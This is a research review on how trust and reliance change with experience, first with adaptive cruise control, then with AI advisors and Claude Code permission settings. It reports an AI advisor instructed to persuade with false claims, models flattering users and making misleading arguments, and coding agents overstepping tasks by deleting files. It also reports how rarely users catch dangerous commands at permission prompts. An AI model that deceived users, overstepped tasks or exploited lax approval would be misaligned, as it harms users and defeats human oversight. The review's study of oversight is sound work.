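Each driver took part for about four hours. They spent 45 minutes on public roads and then drove up and down a test track, where the researchers invited them to text or watch videos. On public roads, the odds that a driver had both hands off the wheel for most of a 15-second sample were 3.1 times as high after the optimistic training (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3). How well the car actually steered made no clear difference.

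Russell and colleagues report a similar result on the track, where they say drivers were three times as likely to let go. Their figure of 3.1 is an odds ratio, however, and an increase from 20% of drivers to 44% would produce it. On public roads, the training made little difference to whether drivers let go at all. They kept a hand on the wheel throughout 66 of 144 samples after cautious training and 63 of 144 after optimistic training, so the difference must lie in how long they let go.

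Midway through the track session, either the car steered over the lane line or the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a much slower one. Training had no significant effect on how quickly drivers responded. Thirteen had not reacted after six seconds, when the researchers stepped in. Several drivers watched the slow vehicle but did not brake, and told the researchers they wanted to "see what the car would do." Their adaptive cruise control (ACC) could slow the car. Volvo's drivers had waited in much the same way, although their car did nothing.

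The two experiments' results for emergencies may differ because only one of the briefings clearly changed trust. Körber and colleagues' introductions produced a medium-sized difference in trust ratings, but the ratings at Virginia Tech did not differ significantly between the two kinds of training. Those two kinds of training also differed only in what drivers heard about the steering, while half of the emergencies involved a slower vehicle ahead. The Virginia Tech drivers had already spent an hour or more learning what the car could do, so the briefing may have mattered less by then.

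### Why knowledge of limits fades

Beggiato and Krems (2013) followed drivers for longer, in an experiment that Beggiato's thesis describes in detail. They divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of the same ACC system. One description was correct, one left out the problems drivers would meet, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

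Participants could work on a visual task throughout each drive, and the researchers recorded how often they completed it, assuming that a driver who expects trouble will put the task aside. Correctly informed drivers did the task less often when a situation arose that the ACC might not handle. Drivers who had read the incomplete description did so only after the system had failed once, and on later drives they also did the task less often in similar situations. The incomplete description therefore left them unprepared for the first failure, which would be dangerous on a real road.

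Trust ratings alone would not have shown this. Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, who were also the ones who took precautions, even though they encountered the system's limits. Among drivers whose description left out the problems, trust fell steadily and did not recover. A good briefing can therefore improve what Lee and See call resolution without lowering trust overall, so that the driver trusts the car on an open road and watches it closely when another vehicle cuts in.

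The group that had read about imaginary problems started with less trust, but theirs also grew. By the second drive, the problems they had not encountered were fading from their understanding of the system, and they were less alert to them. This was harmless because the problems were not real. In the thesis's other study, in which trust levelled off after about 3.5 hours, the 15 drivers new to ACC read the owner's manual and then drove the same route on public roads ten times over two months. The limits in this study were real, but those the drivers did not experience also tended to disappear from their answers about how the system worked.

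Experience can remove a warning from a driver's mind in two ways. If she has read that the car may lose track of a motorcycle, and it then follows a dozen motorcycles without trouble, she has some reason to worry less. If she meets no motorcycles, she learns nothing about how the car handles them, but she also has no occasion to recall the warning. The thesis describes this second process, in which knowledge fades because experience does not reactivate it. The two can feel the same to the driver, because in both cases she remembers only that the car has been fine.

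Drivers can easily forget a limit they were told about before they encounter it. Suppose an owner uses the system for five hours a week and encounters a particular limit once every 100 hours on average. The chance that she has not yet encountered it is 74% after six weeks and still 27% after six months.

### What owners learn in six months

Owners' confidence in their knowledge grows faster than the knowledge itself. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) recruited 39 people who had recently bought their first car with ACC, and 37 completed the six-month study. Participants took the same test six times. It had 20 true-or-false questions, each with a confidence rating, and three traffic scenes in which they predicted what the car would do.

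| | At the start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on what ACC does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Correct on its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Correct overall | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Confidence score | 70.6% | 84.1% |

The rise in confidence was statistically clear, but the rise in knowledge was marginal. Most owners understood from the start what ACC does, though they knew much less about its limits. A person who guessed the true-or-false questions and got every scene wrong would score about 40% on limits, so the owners' initial scores were not far above guessing.

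Carney and colleagues grouped the owners by their final knowledge and confidence. The group that worried them most, 12 of the 37, averaged 67% on knowledge and 90% on confidence. Over the six months, this group's confidence rose by 18.5 points and its knowledge fell by 3.6. The two percentages are not on the same scale, because someone with no confidence in any answer would still score 25% on confidence. Because the researchers formed the groups from final scores, people who happened to do badly on the last test were also bound to look as if they had learned less. Even so, the large rise in confidence without any gain in knowledge is a bad sign.

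The researchers then compared the owners with two groups from an earlier experiment, whom they had chosen and trained to have either a strong or a weak understanding of ACC. The owners' knowledge fell between the two. In a simulator test of 27 owners, they responded more slowly than the strong group to a slow motorcycle that the ACC did not react to, but not significantly more slowly to roadworks or to a vehicle half out of the lane. Drivers may therefore learn more from a short, thorough introduction than from half a year of ownership. But selection could explain part of the strong group's advantage, because its members had passed a screening as well as being trained.

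### Practising rare failures

A simulator can show drivers situations they would otherwise not meet for months. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2023) reports an experiment with 16 people new to ACC, who each drove four times, about a week apart. Every drive had five planned events, three of which were common situations that ACC handles badly, such as slow traffic or fog. For half of the drivers, nothing notable happened in the other two events. The other half met two rare situations that ACC handles badly, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes or a stopped truck that appeared when the vehicle ahead changed lanes.

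Drivers who met the rare situations knew more about the system. They averaged 8.1 on a 54-question test, compared with 5.8 for the other drivers. Scores could range from −30 to 15, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. The other drivers needed all four sessions to reach the level that those who met the rare situations had after one. Drivers who met the rare situations also trusted the system less (3.6 against 4.7) and found the driving more mentally demanding.

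Drivers who had also experienced rare situations had better knowledge, but it did not make them intervene more. In the common situations that both groups met, they switched off the ACC about 15 times out of 96, compared with about 25 times for the others. They may have learned which situations the car could manage, or ordinary trouble may have seemed minor after they had met a swerving vehicle. Each group had only eight people, so one or two cautious drivers could account for the difference. The group with rare events also met five difficult situations per drive instead of three, so their better knowledge may come from more practice rather than from the rarity of the events.

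### Displays of the car's uncertainty

A display can warn the driver when the automation may be unreliable. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simple human-like symbol that signalled when the automation was uncertain. Participants did other tasks while the car drove itself. When the automation failed, those who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision. They also understood better that the system could fail, yet they rated their trust in it higher.

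Helldin and colleagues showed uncertainty as seven bars on the instrument panel. Drivers who saw the bars took control sooner than drivers who didn't, but trusted the automation less. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) points out this conflict. Takeovers improved in both experiments, so the conflict matters less than it seems to. A working display should lower trust among people who expect too much and raise it among those who expect too little, so whether average trust rises or falls depends on who took part and how often the display showed trouble. Drivers may also give a higher rating to a car that shows its limits.

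Drivers can use more than an on-or-off signal. *Automation Transparency* reports a simulator experiment in which people adjusted their behaviour to several levels of displayed uncertainty, and their trust matched the system's performance better. But a bar or symbol does not show what the car is uncertain about. The 2026 paper describes colouring the objects the car has recognised in the driver's view of the road. This improved drivers' awareness of the situation without changing their trust or mental workload. Showing the car's planned path, however, raised trust, which does not help a driver who already trusts the car too much.

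Most of these results come from people who were new to the display. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) had 40 people drive a simulated Level 2 car in several sessions over three weeks. Some had a basic visual display. The others had an indicator at the edge of their vision that showed how close the automation was to its limits, plus sounds from the headrest and feedback through the steering wheel. The automation could stop working in sharp bends, fog, traffic jams or where the lane markings had worn away.

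For example, such an indicator can warn drivers about bends that the steering assistance can't handle. The assistance stops working when the sideways acceleration, *v*²/*r*, is too high, where *v* is the car's speed and *r* is the radius of the bend. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), this acceleration is 2.5 m/s² in a bend with a radius of 250 metres and 5 m/s² in one with a radius of 125 metres. With a map, the car can calculate the acceleration before it reaches the bend and warn the driver in time.

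The fuller display improved drivers' attention, their awareness of what the automation was doing and their trust, but only in some situations. Drivers also learned more about the automation's limits, but this did not necessarily make them drive better when it stopped. In the AAA Foundation's experiment, too, drivers who knew more did not reliably behave better.

The main weakness of these displays is that they can show only problems the car can detect or calculate. At motorway speeds, Ford's ACC was designed not to slow for certain stationary vehicles. The system was not uncertain, so an uncertainty bar might have stayed low until the crash. A low bar could even do harm if drivers treat it as permission to look away. Drivers in Helldin and colleagues' study spent longer on other tasks when they had the bars. That is sensible in a car that can detect when the driver must take over, but it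 would be dangerous in a Level 2 car, which sometimes can't.

### How long the effects last

Drivers' behaviour changed for longest when they read about specific limits and then encountered them. In Beggiato and Krems's study, correctly informed drivers made three drives over six weeks, and encountering the ACC's real limits kept reminding them of what they had read. The effects of general praise or caution have been measured only over much shorter periods, 17 minutes in Körber and colleagues' experiment and a single visit at Virginia Tech.

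Experiencing a failure also changes behaviour, but the change may not last. After the staged emergency at Virginia Tech, the odds that drivers mostly had their hands off the wheel fell by half, and they spent eight percentage points less of their time looking away during the video task, even though the researchers had told them to expect no more planned surprises. The researchers followed them for only five more runs of about three minutes each, and had no comparison group that kept driving without an emergency.

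Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that drivers in a simulated Level 3 car monitored it more as soon as the automation began to fail, and less again as soon as the failure ended. Their trust dropped at once but recovered fully over time. In contrast, the fall in trust among Beggiato and Krems's uninformed drivers lasted, probably because they encountered the ACC's limits again on each drive.

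Trust ratings may not change after a failure. At Virginia Tech they did not change significantly after the emergency, although drivers changed what they did with their hands and where they looked. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), a study of 26 ACC users and non-users, found that participants understood the system better after it failed but trusted it as much as before. A carmaker that judged its briefings by trust ratings could therefore discard an effective one.

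Beggiato's thesis recommends that cars periodically remind drivers of limits they have not encountered, for example on the central screen. Unlike attention reminders, which only tell drivers to watch, these would tell them what to watch for. None of these experiments tested such reminders. They would have to appear fairly often, because in the simulator drivers' knowledge of problems they had not encountered was already fading by the second of three drives in six weeks. A reminder at the annual service would come far too late.

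## What driving predicts for AI assistants, and what experiments find

In experiments, people mostly follow an AI assistant's advice from their first conversation with it, before it has a track record. Good experience may therefore contribute less to over-reliance on AI than to over-reliance on driver assistance, and a lack of correction may contribute more.

### What the driving results predict

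The driving results suggest four ways in which people's use of an AI assistant should change with experience.

| Prediction | Basis in driving | Result with AI that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free use raises reliance | New users' trust in adaptive cruise control rose over the first few hours, then levelled off | People accept a wrong answer more often after several right ones |
| Checking falls | Two of three groups of Volvo drivers did more other things with Pilot Assist late in the month | People look up fewer answers, or get worse at telling right from wrong |
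| An error causes only a brief dip | Simulator drivers watched the car more while it was failing, then less again | Reliance falls after a wrong answer and soon recovers |
| Warnings change behaviour more than belief | Drivers who knew the limits of adaptive cruise control took precautions while their trust kept rising | Warned users accept fewer wrong answers but report the same trust |

The prediction that trust dips only briefly has the weakest support. Drivers who were given a description of adaptive cruise control that left out its problems lost trust when they encountered those problems, and did not regain it.

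All four predictions could hold for cars and still fail for AI advice. The most important difference is probably that an AI user may never notice a wrong answer. When a car keeps driving towards a stopped vehicle, the failure is obvious within seconds. Someone who gets bad tax advice from a chatbot may find out a year later or not at all. Meanwhile, they will count the advice as a success, which should make over-reliance worse.

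AI users also tend to have more time. Drivers on Volvo's test track had three seconds to act once the lead car moved aside, whereas someone reading an answer can usually check it elsewhere before acting. But checking takes more effort than glancing at the road. If a glance takes half a second and checking a legal reference takes ten minutes, the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do must be 1,200 times greater to justify the check than to justify the glance.

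Tasks also vary more than in driving. A user might ask about a recipe, a contract and a rash in one evening, and ten good recipes are little evidence of how well the assistant reads contracts. Yet Biswas and colleagues found that people carry their impressions from one task to the next. Beyond those impressions, the AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task did not affect what people expected.

Finally, the assistant can change. Volvo updated Pilot Assist twice in 13 months, but an AI company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. The user's good experience was then with a system they no longer use. Updates can also leave people with too little trust, since someone who gave up on an assistant after early mistakes may never discover that it has improved.

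### Five conversations with an advisor

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues describe four experiments that track reliance from one conversation to the next. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size (on day nine, not day five). Participants got about half of the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

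In the first experiment, the advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Jones and colleagues gave it an answer to defend in each conversation and told it to be as persuasive as possible, using false information if necessary. The 123 participants, all psychology students, knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

For the first four conversations, the researchers randomly gave each participant an advisor that was always right, right half the time or never right. The advisor agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. Participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question the participant had been very unsure about. This time the advisor always disagreed, and it was right about half the time, whatever its earlier record.

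The table shows how often participants ended up with the advisor's answer when it had disagreed with them.

| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Never right | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The changes over the first four conversations look like the rise and fall of trust that the driving results predict, but they are weak evidence. The advisor disagreed in only half of these conversations, so each figure is based on about 20 people, and the rise from 80% to 95% is a difference of about three people. The advisor that was always right also argued for correct answers, which may be easier to defend. In the first conversation, before anyone had seen its record, it was already 24 points ahead of the advisor that was never right.

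The fifth conversation is a fairer test, and Jones and colleagues had chosen it in advance as their main comparison. Participants followed the advisor that had always been right significantly more often than the one that had always been wrong. For 24 participants, the advisor with the perfect record now argued for a wrong answer, and 23 of them accepted it.

Even the advisor that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of its participants. Some of them might have switched anyway because they were so unsure. Jones and colleagues put the chance of this at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's confidence from 0 to 1. Average confidence was 0.21, which gives about 40%, so the advisor had a clear effect. Yet these participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They seem to have followed an advisor they distrusted because they had even less confidence in themselves, a possibility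 that Lee and See describe for operators of automatic controllers.

### The same conversations without feedback

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 other students, who did not see the correct answers between conversations. This time, the advisor's record made no reliable difference. In the fifth conversation, the advisor persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had never been right. With rates this high, a good record could not have increased reliance much, but a bad record could have reduced it substantially and did not.

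The participants noticed some signs of error. They rated the advisor that was always right as making fewer mistakes, and in the early conversations they accepted false answers less often than true ones. But they did not carry these doubts over to the advisor's next answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

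People who are confident in a correct answer are somewhat harder to persuade. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in a correct answer, compared with 60% of those who were 90% confident. But people's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether they are right, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade.

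### Static hints and confirmed success

A third experiment, with 420 students, corrected two weaknesses. Jones and colleagues assigned participants at random to receive feedback or not, so the comparison no longer depended on separate groups of students tested at different times. For the fifth question, they also chose one that the participant had answered correctly and with high confidence, averaging 95%. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone it persuaded was over-relying on it.

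Half of the participants saw a static hint instead of having a conversation. The hint was a single line stating which answer was supposedly correct, without reasons. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer in the final round.

| Form of advice | Feedback, always right before | Feedback, never right before | No feedback, always right before | No feedback, never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
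| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Only about 3% would have switched by chance. With feedback, a good record made the advice much more persuasive. Without feedback, the advisor that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive in conversation than the one that had always been right, but this difference could be due to chance.

Conversations persuaded 42% of people overall, while hints persuaded 17%. A good record made both more persuasive, and the main analysis did not find a larger effect for conversations. Participants may therefore have learned how often a source was right, as they might with a weather forecast, rather than building a rapport with the advisor.

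Feedback reduces over-reliance once it reveals errors, but until then it gives people a reason to trust the system more. Among those who talked to an advisor with a perfect record, 67% gave up their correct answer if they had seen that record confirmed, compared with 38% if they had not. Jones and colleagues had not planned to compare these groups, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance in groups of roughly 50. This comparison is also the closest parallel to a driver meeting the system's first failure after an hour without trouble.

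### Human advisors

In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online talked either to another participant or to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. All of them received feedback, and their advisor had been right either every time or half the time. Nobody told them whether their advisor was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

The AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, and human advisors won 50%. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if its record was perfect and 55% if its record was mixed. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

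The experiment compared AI with human advisors who were not experts. These advisors had to defend whichever answer they were assigned, and some made up facts, such as Mount Everest being less than a mile tall, even when the answer was correct. Jones and colleagues suggest that poor explanations may have kept the advisors from getting credit for being right. People might well give a doctor or an engineer more credit for a good record.

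On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. But when GPT-5 defended a wrong answer, it made misleading statements more often than GPT-4.5 did (84% against 66%). A person who had learned to recognise the older model's bad arguments might miss the newer one's.

All these persuasion rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, so the comparisons between groups are more informative than the rates. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the advisor was trying to change their minds. A typical assistant makes mistakes by accident and may back down when a user objects. Jones and colleagues note that other studies of AI persuasion typically find shifts of 5 to 15 percentage points, while theirs found shifts as high as 48.

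### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it through success. In the fourth experiment, the rise from 83% to 90% for the AI with the perfect record could be due to chance.

Guo and Yang's model is consistent with this, because a few more successes hardly change a belief that is already high and firmly held. Biswas and colleagues' reanalysis of their own data also fits. People were more likely to change their estimate of the AI's accuracy when an outcome was further from what they had expected, and a right answer doesn't surprise someone who expects the AI to be right.

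But good experience may still have made the AI more persuasive, and the comparison between first and final conversations could have hidden this effect. The AI was defending a true answer in about 80% of the first disagreements but only half of the final ones, and true answers were somewhat easier to defend. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations with a similar mix of true and false answers, a good record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this analysis, and the evidence became marginal when they used a larger set of first conversations.

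The participants had probably also used a chatbot before the experiments. More than 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week by 2025, and many of these students had probably asked it hundreds of questions. If they had rarely discovered its mistakes, that experience could explain their high starting trust. Trust would then grow as the driving results suggest, but the experiments would have begun too late to observe it. Testing this would require people who had never used a chatbot, and they are now hard to find on a university campus.

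### Good calibration and under-reliance

People can learn to judge an AI well if they see the correct answer every time and the AI gives a usable sign of when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common in a one-second animation. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so participants could rely only on the AI's stated confidence. After each of 50 trials, they found out whether they had judged correctly.

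When high confidence meant that the AI was usually right, participants' accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten, and the share of wrong answers they believed fell from 48% to 18%. They learned about as well when the AI was consistently overconfident. Participants whose AI was more often right when it was less confident improved from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never properly learned the pattern.

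The task was ideal for learning because the AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. With an assistant that made one mistake in every 100 answers, they would have needed about 2,500 answers to see as many.

Feedback helped much less when participants had to judge medical advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 invented cases, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong, and participants learned after each decision whether the recommendation was right. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. The acceptance rate may be slightly too low because the researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections.

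The participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. Their overall trust fell by only about half a point over the 21 cases. Learning that the previous recommendation was wrong does not help a nurse judge whether the next one is wrong, unless the errors follow a pattern she can recognise.

Other experiments found people relying on AI too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the US public followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 9% of trials and rejected correct advice in 45%. For 516 cadets at the US Military Academy, the figures were 4% and 44%. These percentages appear to be shares of the whole sample rather than of the people who received wrong or correct advice, so the low rate of following wrong advice may partly reflect how rarely people received any.

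*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors among them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded, and the study used these bids to measure reliance. Someone who expected the tool to work nine times out of ten could reasonably pay up to 45 cents.

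| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Average winnings at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The bids fell by six cents while the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents. People undervalued the most reliable tool by the widest margin, so they were too cautious and also responded too little to the evidence. Some may have doubted that they could write a good enough instruction for it, or disliked the risk of losing money. Whether the errors had been on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to their bids.

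The form of the advice may partly explain why these studies found less reliance than Jones and colleagues did. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, both before and after seeing a one-line AI recommendation. Over 160 rounds, the recommendation moved their estimates by an average of seven percentage points. The estimates moved further when people had been confident and the AI contradicted them, in both early and late rounds. A short verdict, like a static hint, gives people little reason to change their minds, whereas a chatbot can answer each objection.

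### Longer use

Trust can rise quickly, then keep rising for some people and fall for others. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49% of students trusted a coding assistant more after a lecture that introduced it, and 17% trusted it less. Among those whose trust had risen, it clearly rose further for 49% after a longer project and clearly fell for 40%. Programmers get some of the feedback that other uses of AI lack, because faulty code often fails when run. This may be why so many students changed their minds, although trust surveys alone cannot show what errors they had seen.

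Studies of longer use disagree about whether errors have a lasting effect on trust. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of regular chatbot users, found that their appreciation and use of the AI surged at first. Its failures then did little to change their opinion, because they felt that it made them more capable and that this outweighed its mistakes. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals also came to trust an AI system more over time, although they knew it was imperfect.

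By contrast, participants in *Interacting with fallible AI* lost trust when an image classifier's advice got worse, and did not fully regain it when the advice improved. These shifts seemed to require many errors or long exposure to them. A single mistake by a useful assistant may therefore have little effect on trust, but a period of bad advice can cause a lasting loss. Some driving experiments instead found a brief dip. However, the regular users had also chosen to keep using AI, so they would not have included people who had permanently lost trust in it.

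There is less evidence on whether people check AI answers less often as they gain experience. Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who consulted outside sources, so they could not measure checking. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (2026), Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues made checking easy by placing hospital discharge instructions next to an AI-written version. For some participants, they altered important medical details in three places in the AI version. In two experiments, with 338 students and 563 online workers, people trusted the accurate versions more, but the difference was smaller among those who said they depended heavily on AI.

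This is consistent with regular use making people less careful, but careless readers may also be more likely to become dependent on AI. Ahmed and colleagues measured dependence with a questionnaire rather than varying it experimentally. They also recorded trust rather than whether anyone compared the two texts, so a heavy user might have spotted an error and thought it unimportant.

Warnings do not seem to work as well as the driving results would suggest. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, encouraging people to distrust wrong advice did not improve their performance. Jones and colleagues told all their participants to think critically because the advisor might be wrong, but without feedback, about nine in ten still switched to its answer on questions they were unsure about. The study had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped a little. But it was as general as telling a driver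 to be careful, whereas the drivers who took precautions with adaptive cruise control had read about specific situations it could not handle.

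## How people's supervision of AI agents changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, let it act without asking permission about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it nearly twice as often. They may be checking less with experience, as some drivers did over four weeks, or they may have found a better way to check.

### How an agent asks for permission

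A user gives a coding agent a task in ordinary language. The agent takes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, then reads the result and chooses the next action. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

Under manual approval, the agent shows the user the command or edit and waits for a yes or no before acting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the default settings required approval for every command and every change to a file. The auto-approve setting removes this step. The user can still interrupt the agent, stopping it in the middle of a turn to correct or redirect it. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default on most of its plans, so the figures below mostly describe people who had to turn on auto-approve themselves.

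Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. Over ten minutes, the agent asks for permission to run the tests, edit two files, install a package and delete a folder that looks like a leftover. The first four actions are harmless, but deleting the folder would destroy the only copy of a backup. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) describes agents that similarly went beyond a user's harmless request, such as by deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user had never mentioned.

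Users may not be able to tell one approval request from another, because the prompt shows a command rather than its effect. A request to run a script looks the same whatever the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them, and auto-approve contributed to 80. These counts don't show how risky auto-approve is, because they leave out sessions that nobody reported.

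### Two readings of the Claude Code data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have completed.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

One reading is that oversight erodes, as in Lee and See's loop, and harmful actions that a prompt might have caught now go through.

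Anthropic favours the other reading, that users change how they supervise. A new user who approves every step seldom needs to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. The main evidence for this is that experienced users interrupt more often, which they would have little reason to do if they had stopped watching.

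But many interruptions aren't attempts to catch a mistake. Anthropic used its Claude model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The interruption rate also covers all interactive sessions, with and without auto-approve, so it does not measure how closely people watch the agent when auto-approve is on.

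The most useful figure would be the share of harmful actions that users stop in time, measured at different levels of experience, both with auto-approve and with approval prompts. If experienced users with auto-approve stopped as large a share as new users with prompts, the change would be a sensible way to save effort. The figure would need to exclude late interruptions, because a user who interrupts ten seconds after the agent has deleted a folder was watching but did not prevent the harm.

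### Selection, settings and better models

Both rates could rise with experience even if no one became more trusting or more watchful, because the most experienced users may differ from the rest. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use.

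Suppose 80 of 100 new users are cautious and use auto-approve in 10% of their sessions, while the other 20 are bold and use it in 60%. The average is 20%. If all the bold users reach 750 sessions but only 13 of the cautious ones do, the average among those who remain is 40%, even though nobody has changed how often they use auto-approve. Following the same people from their first session onwards would remove this problem.

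Because manual approval was the default, some of the early rise in automatic approval may reflect people discovering the setting. Anthropic also released better models during the period, so a user's 750th session may have used a better model than their tenth. If the agent made fewer serious mistakes by then, checking less was reasonable. Comparing new and experienced users in the same week would separate the effect of experience from that of better models. Anthropic acknowledges that interruptions may have risen because experienced users attempt harder tasks. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

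People's supervision of AI agents seems to change more slowly than the trust of Beggiato's drivers in adaptive cruise control, which levelled off after about three and a half hours. Auto-approve was still becoming more common after hundreds of sessions. According to Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which would come to more than 400 hours over five months. One reason may be that coding tasks vary more than motorway driving and faulty code often fails visibly, so users keep finding reasons to be cautious. Trust is also different from the decision to change a setting, which may come much later. Some users must have made that decision quickly, though, since new users already used auto-approve in a fifth of sessions.

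### Approval fatigue

Attention to permission prompts can fall much faster, within a single session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It reports that users accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%, and adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently don't accept everything the agent shows them, although they may reject a plan just to refine it.

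People may approve most requests because most are harmless, so, as with AI advice, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure detection directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

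Those rates may be lower than they would be in ordinary work. The testers were in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach a 50th prompt, in which case some of the decline reflects a change in who was being measured. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval, so it had a reason to look for weaknesses in manual approval.

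If an agent makes *N* requests, a share *b* of them is harmful, and the user detects a share *d* of the harmful ones, then *N* × *b* × (1 − *d*) harmful actions go through. For example, an agent might make 10,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, and the user might approve 97% of all requests and reject the other 300.

| Share of harmful requests detected | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions rejected |
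|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 200 |
| 17% | 83 | 283 |
| 5% | 95 | 295 |

All three users have the same approval rate. That rate limits how many harmful requests a user can stop only when harmful requests outnumber rejections. If 5% of the requests were harmful, a user would approve at least 200 of the 500 harmful ones, however good their judgement.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions. A user who reviews every prompt but detects only 5% of the harmful actions would let 95 through. With auto-approve and no interruptions, all 100 would go through. If the user watched the agent and stopped ten in time, only 90 would. This is the best argument for Anthropic's interpretation, but it only works if the harm unfolds slowly or the user can undo it. It also assumes that the user was already reviewing prompts badly, since a careful reviewer would give up much more protection by turning on auto-approve.

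People catch more when prompts are few and describe actions in plain words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions. Of these people, 88% let the assistant call the airport, which many probably welcomed, but 35% let it read their bank transactions and 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

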